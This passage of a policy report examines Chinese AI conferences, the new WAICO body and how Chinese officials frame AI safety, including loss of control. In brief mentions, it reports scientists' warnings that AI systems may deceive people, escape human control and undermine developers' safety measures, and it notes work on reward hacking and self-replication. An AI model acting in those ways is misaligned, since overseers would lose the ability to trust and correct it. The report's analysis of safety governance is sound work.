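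The other reading is based on WAICO's plans for training and access to computing power, which are also the aims of the Global Fund for AI that Guterres promoted in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that China has promoted WAICO as a complement to the UN's efforts since before the organization's charter was public. One of WAICO's listed functions is to bring global AI governance closer to the UN process. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), though that polite remark is not a UN endorsement.

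Graylin judges that the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about the substance. Distinguishing between training and standards may be more useful. A country can send its engineers both to courses in Shanghai and to a UN centre without any conflict, but following two sets of technical standards is harder, and a country that builds its public services on Chinese systems will find it expensive to change later. If WAICO becomes a rival to the UN, it will probably do so through its work on standards, and its first work programme should show how much of that work the members want.

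### Industrial policy at the ZGC Forum

The ZGC Forum's announcements are mostly domestic. China Youth Daily (2026) lists four from the 2026 opening: policies for the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei international innovation centre, an open science initiative, China's top ten scientific advances of 2025 and a list of 189 engineering frontiers. The last two are rankings and have no policy force.

The innovation centre is a plan for Beijing and neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei province to work together on research and industry. The new policies promote regional cooperation, AI-driven industry and the recruitment of foreign talent. Measures like these can matter a great deal to a company. Graylin and colleagues mention that Chinese local governments can offer office space, some computing power and access to city leaders, and that companies often value this access most. Local leaders also have their own reasons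 to act on an industrial policy, because higher authorities judge them on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. It is unclear how much they will spend on these policies.

Cheng and Yang reported that, under the open science initiative, China promised to open ten large projects, including particle observatories and fusion devices, to researchers from around the world. One of the ten, a network for monitoring space weather, had already served 267 organisations in 18 countries. The initiative is an example of Chinese science diplomacy and has very little to do with AI.

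Two days later, on the forum's AI day, the new Beijing Artificial Intelligence Association and Zhongguancun Artificial Intelligence Open Source Alliance began work, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Such organisations can bring companies together and pass messages between them and officials, but they don't regulate anyone. The alliance is a sign that Beijing wants its companies to share software, and its value depends on whether they do.

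Beijing's formal AI policies take effect independently of the Zhongguancun Forum. In May 2023, the month of that year's forum, the municipal government published measures to promote artificial general intelligence, covering computing power, training data and algorithms. Their authority came from an official notice to the city's departments and districts. Zhongguancun Science City issued a plan for applying AI across its area in August 2024, about four months after that year's forum.

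The forum was later useful for displaying the results. In November 2026, at an event in the forum's year-round series, the organisers presented 67 projects selected that year under the 2024 plan, ranging from battery research to disaster warnings, according to Beijing Daily's *人工智能赋能城市从“被展示”迈向“被使用” 中关村人工智能与未来城市论坛举行* (2026). These projects are better evidence of follow-through than most conference announcements offer, but the people who promote the plan chose the examples.

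### Models and software at the BAAI Conference

Announcements at the BAAI Conference are mainly research results. CGTN (2026) reported that in June 2026 BAAI released Physis-v0.1, which it describes as the first general world model. The version number suggests an early product. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, said that AI systems still have trouble in real surroundings, where a robot may not recognise that an object is fragile, and that world models could help.

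Nobody has to use a BAAI model, but its release suggests what a research institute with close ties to the Beijing government thinks is worth working on. Robotics is also a priority for China's leaders, who hope that AI in machines will raise growth. The launch alone doesn't show whether the institute is following that priority or helped to shape it.

FlagOS, BAAI's open-source software for AI chips, has a clearer connection to policy. An AI model runs a few basic mathematical operations many times, and each make of chip needs its own low-level code to run them efficiently. Most developers write for Nvidia's chips, so moving a model to a Chinese chip means rewriting and retuning much of that code. FlagOS puts a common layer between the model and the chip, so developers can do more of the work once and use it on chips from several manufacturers.

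American export controls limit China's access to the best Nvidia chips, and Chinese laboratories told Graylin that adapting their models to domestic chips takes a good deal of engineering time. Software that reduced that work would help a national policy succeed, even though the software is not a policy.

BAAI presented version 2.0 of FlagOS at the ZGC Forum in March 2026, on the same day as the new open-source alliance, rather than at its own conference in June. The forum offered an audience of officials, investors and companies that could use the software. The BAAI Conference is better suited to discussing how such software works. The success of FlagOS will depend on how many chipmakers and developers adopt it.

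### Where binding rules and national plans appear

The most important Chinese AI documents of recent years were issued outside these conferences. In August 2025, a month after WAIC, the State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions, a national plan for using AI throughout the economy and public services. In Chinese administration, "opinions" can mean an instruction from the centre. The State Council addressed these to provincial governments and ministries, and set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. Li Qiang had used the phrase "AI Plus" in his report to the legislature in March 2024, and the 2025 Action Plan used it again in July. People at WAIC would have heard the phrase, but the target and the instructions came in the State Council's document the following month.

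Regulators also issue their rules separately from the conferences. In July 2023, about a week after that year's WAIC opened, the cyberspace administration and six other agencies issued binding rules for generative AI services as an official order.

Even the main technical guidance on AI safety was released outside these three conferences. The AI Safety Governance Framework first appeared at China's National Cybersecurity Awareness Week in September 2024, and a second version followed at the same event a year later, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is not law, but a national standards committee backs it and it gives developers detailed measures to apply. The cyberspace administration chose its own event over WAIC in both years, although it was among WAIC's hosts in 2025.

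WAICO is a partial exception because governments signed a treaty in Shanghai, but the treaty did not bind China until the legislature approved it in Beijing almost four months later.

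## How much attention AI safety receives

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* could mean several different things. Four concerns come up most often:

- content control, which means keeping what AI systems produce within the state's rules on information, especially on politically sensitive topics
- cybersecurity, the protection of networks, data and infrastructure from attack
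- misuse for weapons, where people use AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where AI systems act in ways that people can no longer direct or stop

A filter that keeps a chatbot off forbidden topics doesn't stop an AI agent from ignoring its instructions, but Chinese officials could describe work on either problem as *anquan*. English versions don't make clear which is meant. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, notes that Chinese AI policy documents switch between "safety" and "security" without much logic.

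"Controllable", another word Chinese officials use often, is just as ambiguous. In the 2010s it referred loosely to the state's control over AI technology, according to Sheehan. Since the early 2020s it has also meant human control over AI systems, and it now appears in discussions of industrial machinery too.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, showed growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's usual focus on information content. Officials can therefore raise loss of control while still caring about content.

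### Safety sessions at WAIC

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2024 and 16 in 2025. WAIC had over 100 smaller forums in 2025, so safety and governance made up about a sixth of them at most. "Governance" is a broad label that includes subjects such as training for developing countries. The 2026 conference had 158 forums, but there is no confirmed count of those on safety and governance. If the number stayed at 16, their share fell to about a tenth. AI applications and computing power had the most forums that year, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*.

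The bigger change in 2025 was on the main programme, where WAIC held its first plenary session devoted to safety. The three-hour session was organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of Chinese institutions, including BAAI, that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA launched publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the coalition's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s.

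Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, told the plenary that the government had supported the founding of CnAISDA, which no official had publicly confirmed before. Yu Xiaohui runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that tests AI systems and helps to write standards. Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The warning is useful evidence because it is specific, while most officials refer to "risks" in general.

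CnAISDA also used the plenary to release an updated set of voluntary company commitments, first published in December 2024. The first five cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and openness about models. The sixth used to cover research on frontier AI safety, and companies now also promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and do more to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. The new version doesn't define the frontier risks, and it drops the old one's references to agents and robots. A new seventh commitment covers taking part in international dialogue.

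Five companies joined the original 17 signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity vendors Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. These additions are therefore weak evidence about the laboratories that build the most advanced models. CAICT has also collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic. An outsider could not use them to check whether a particular company tests its models for help with weapons or for loss of control.

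Elsewhere on the 2025 programme, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. This is the clearest known link between a safety warning at WAIC and someone with access to the top leadership, though it doesn't show what Zheng told the Politburo.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, presented more technical work. It wrote a framework with Concordia AI for managing risks from frontier AI, which sets warning signs and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception by AI systems and self-replication. The researchers then tested 18 leading models against those warning signs and red lines. The framework is voluntary, but it covers misuse and loss of control in far more detail than the company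 commitments do.

### Scientists' meetings beside the conference

The most direct warnings came from scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought Chinese and foreign experts together in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before WAIC. Their statement, the Shanghai Consensus, warns that future AI systems may deceive people and escape human control, and that some current systems already show a tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures. It calls for safety assurances from frontier developers, red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and investment in systems that are safe by design.

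Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed the Shanghai Consensus, as did the former diplomat Fu Ying and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. It is good evidence of what these people think, but it isn't a WAIC document, and no government adopted it.

Officials heard some of the same concerns. Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, before the 2025 conference and a vice-minister of science during it. The official accounts of both meetings mention safety only in general terms, but Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about risks such as loss of control, so these risks probably came up in the meetings too.

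Concordia AI has run a safety forum at the World AI Conference since at least 2024. It listed that year's topics as safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the 2026 forum covered the release of model weights and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

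CnAISDA's known event at the 2026 conference was a closed-door evening discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, attended by just over 70 people. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) reports that Yao named three risks there, none of them content control: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The participants included foreign embassy officials, which fits CnAISDA's role as China's contact point for safety institutes abroad.

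Tsinghua's own forum the same day attracted more than 300 people but was only partly about safety. The institute's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes the launch of a framework for assessing the risks of AI agents, along with an index of national AI capacity and a youth competition. A list of "safety and governance" forums would probably include this one, so counting such forums is not a good way to measure concern about loss of control.

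### The safety clauses in WAIC's official texts

The safety clauses of the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan are mainly about methods. The plan calls for risk assessments, emergency response, shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise, and exchanges of threat information. It also supports more research on interpretability (the study of how AI models reach their results), ways to trace misuse, and safety guidelines for open-source developers.

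Most of these tools would work for any of the four concerns. Countries could use a shared testing platform to check whether AI models produce banned content or whether they help users make biological weapons. The plan is therefore good evidence that Chinese diplomats support international work on safety, but weak evidence of which dangers they have in mind.

The 2026 Chair's Statement is more specific. Points 7 to 10, in Jiemian's copy, deal with safety:

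- Point 7 calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control.
- Point 8 concerns the threat that frontier AI poses to finance, electricity, telecoms and transport, and asks the world's leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and with guardrails.
- Point 9 asks for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and for ways to trace their actions.
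- Point 10 deals with misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and proposes crisis mechanisms on a global scale.

Cybersecurity gets the most concrete treatment in the statement. This fits the wider discussion in China. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told Sixth Tone that people there were talking more about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Point 8 may also be aimed partly at American companies, which build the most capable models. The statement doesn't use the phrase "loss of control". Point 9 comes closest to the idea, because limits on an agent's authority could help contain one that misbehaves, but they could equally serve to establish who is liable when an agent makes a bad purchase.

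### Xi's speech and its summary

Near the end of his speech at the 2026 conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control (*shikong*). The official English translation has "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January, Xi had raised similar concerns about future technologies in general.

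The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits the line and almost all of the passage around it, including a classical quotation about adapting to change. Because so much else was cut and the full English text came out the same day, the ministry was probably shortening the speech rather than hiding the line from foreigners. A reader who relied on the summary would still miss the most notable safety remark in the speech.

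The summary does keep Xi's call for AI to stay "always under human control", but that call was not new. Sheehan traces the formula to 2021 ethical norms written by experts advising the science ministry, and it also appeared in Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Premier Li Qiang said at WAIC in 2025 that people should always control AI.

The full English text differs from the Chinese in another place. In Chinese, Xi uses a stock policy phrase, saying that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). In the English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The translation loses the balance between the two aims and makes safety sound like more of a priority than in the original.

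Even the new line is ambiguous, because Chinese officials have also used "loss of control" for industrial systems that go wrong, as Sheehan points out. He adds that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mainly about content, with some attention to data and cybersecurity. Xi may therefore not have runaway AI in mind when he calls for emergency response systems earlier in the speech.

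### Safety at the two Beijing conferences

Concordia AI's counts cover only WAIC, so it is harder to judge how much time the BAAI Conference and the ZGC Forum give to safety. The clearest evidence for the BAAI Conference comes from 2023, when Sam Altman, appearing by video, asked China to help shape AI safety guidelines. Hinton also took part that year. Safety was therefore a topic for main speakers at the BAAI Conference two years before WAIC held a plenary on it.

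The evidence for later years is mostly indirect. In 2026 the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie appeared with a BAAI security researcher, which suggests a discussion closer to cybersecurity than to loss of control. That year's programme also included AI self-evolution, which is close to the self-improvement that worried Zheng in Shanghai, but the session title doesn't show whether researchers discussed it as a goal or a danger. BAAI's role in founding CnAISDA is better evidence that the institute takes part in safety work, though much of that work happens outside its conference.

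The confirmed announcements from the ZGC Forum's 2026 AI day were about industry and open-source software. They don't show what speakers said about ethics or risk in the core forum or the six parallel sessions.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who opened the forum that year, has spoken strongly about AI risk, most notably at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes his warning that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. The official summary of his 2026 address in Beijing focuses on other subjects, but he may still have discussed risk, since the summary of Xi's speech left out a remark on loss of control.

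### What the change in language means

Analysts disagree about how much the language on safety at WAIC in 2026 revealed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a small but meaningful shift. She writes in DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly, near the end of a speech, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. He had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks the shift came about because Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones, so their risks seem less distant and China has more reason to show foreign customers that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether action will follow.

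Arcesati is less sure that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. She cites an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi spoke, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

Part of this disagreement is over Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks". Lu treats its prominence as a sign of seriousness, and Arcesati thinks "inherent" could refer to safety flaws in how models are designed. The 2025 framework uses "inherent" for flaws in models and algorithms, but also for poor training data. Geopolitechs' summary of the 2024 framework lists the extreme case of AI escaping human control under "derivative" risks, alongside job losses and electricity use. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include loss of control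 without giving it special importance.

Alvin Wang Graylin's account is the least encouraging for people who worry about loss of control. Graylin and colleagues report that his contacts close to the regulators said safety in practice meant security and information control, with fairly little attention to weapons misuse. Laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance with the rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest in it.

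Paul Triolo, who writes in the same collection, left the same conference believing that the meaning of *anquan* had begun to change. The two accounts can largely be reconciled, because Graylin reports on laboratories and people close to the regulators, while Triolo's evidence comes mainly from institutes that evaluate models and study their risks. These institutes may well be ahead of the government. Triolo notes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably the most capable of them, has legal authority to test other companies' models before release.

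Events since July support parts of each view. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the combination of AI and biology. This favours Lu's view and suggests that the regulator is concerned with more than content. Later that month, the newsletter covered a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. However, the framework is guidance, and a regulator can flag a risk without requiring companies to address it.

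Some official bodies still give loss of control a fairly low priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk in a report but ranks it medium to low because it seems unlikely in the near term. TC260, the standards committee that publishes the safety framework, identifies 11 threats in a 90-page study of AI agents and also focuses on near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But the committee's proposed measures include limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control.

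The binding rules that took effect on 15 July, two days before WAIC opened, cover AI services that imitate human personalities. They ban virtual partners for minors and designs that encourage emotional dependence. This is a real safety measure, but it has little to do with any of the four concerns.

In October, Concordia AI's newsletter discussed new export controls on AI. Their motive is ambiguous, as Arcesati expected when she wrote, before they appeared, that such controls might reflect concern about dangerous models or a wish to stop Chinese technology from leaking abroad. The second motive fits better, because an export control limits who can obtain a technology and doesn't make it safer for users in China. The newsletter judged that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

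The laboratories' behaviour has changed a little since Graylin's visit. The newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing the task properly. In October it also reported curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi models. These steps suggest that safety work at Chinese laboratories goes beyond paperwork, though the companies may have acted with regulators or foreign customers in mind. The change to Kimi also addressed cyber misuse rather than loss of control.

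Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. Experts had circulated draft AI laws by October, but such drafts have no legal force. As of early December 2026, no confirmed Chinese rule required developers to test their models for loss of control.
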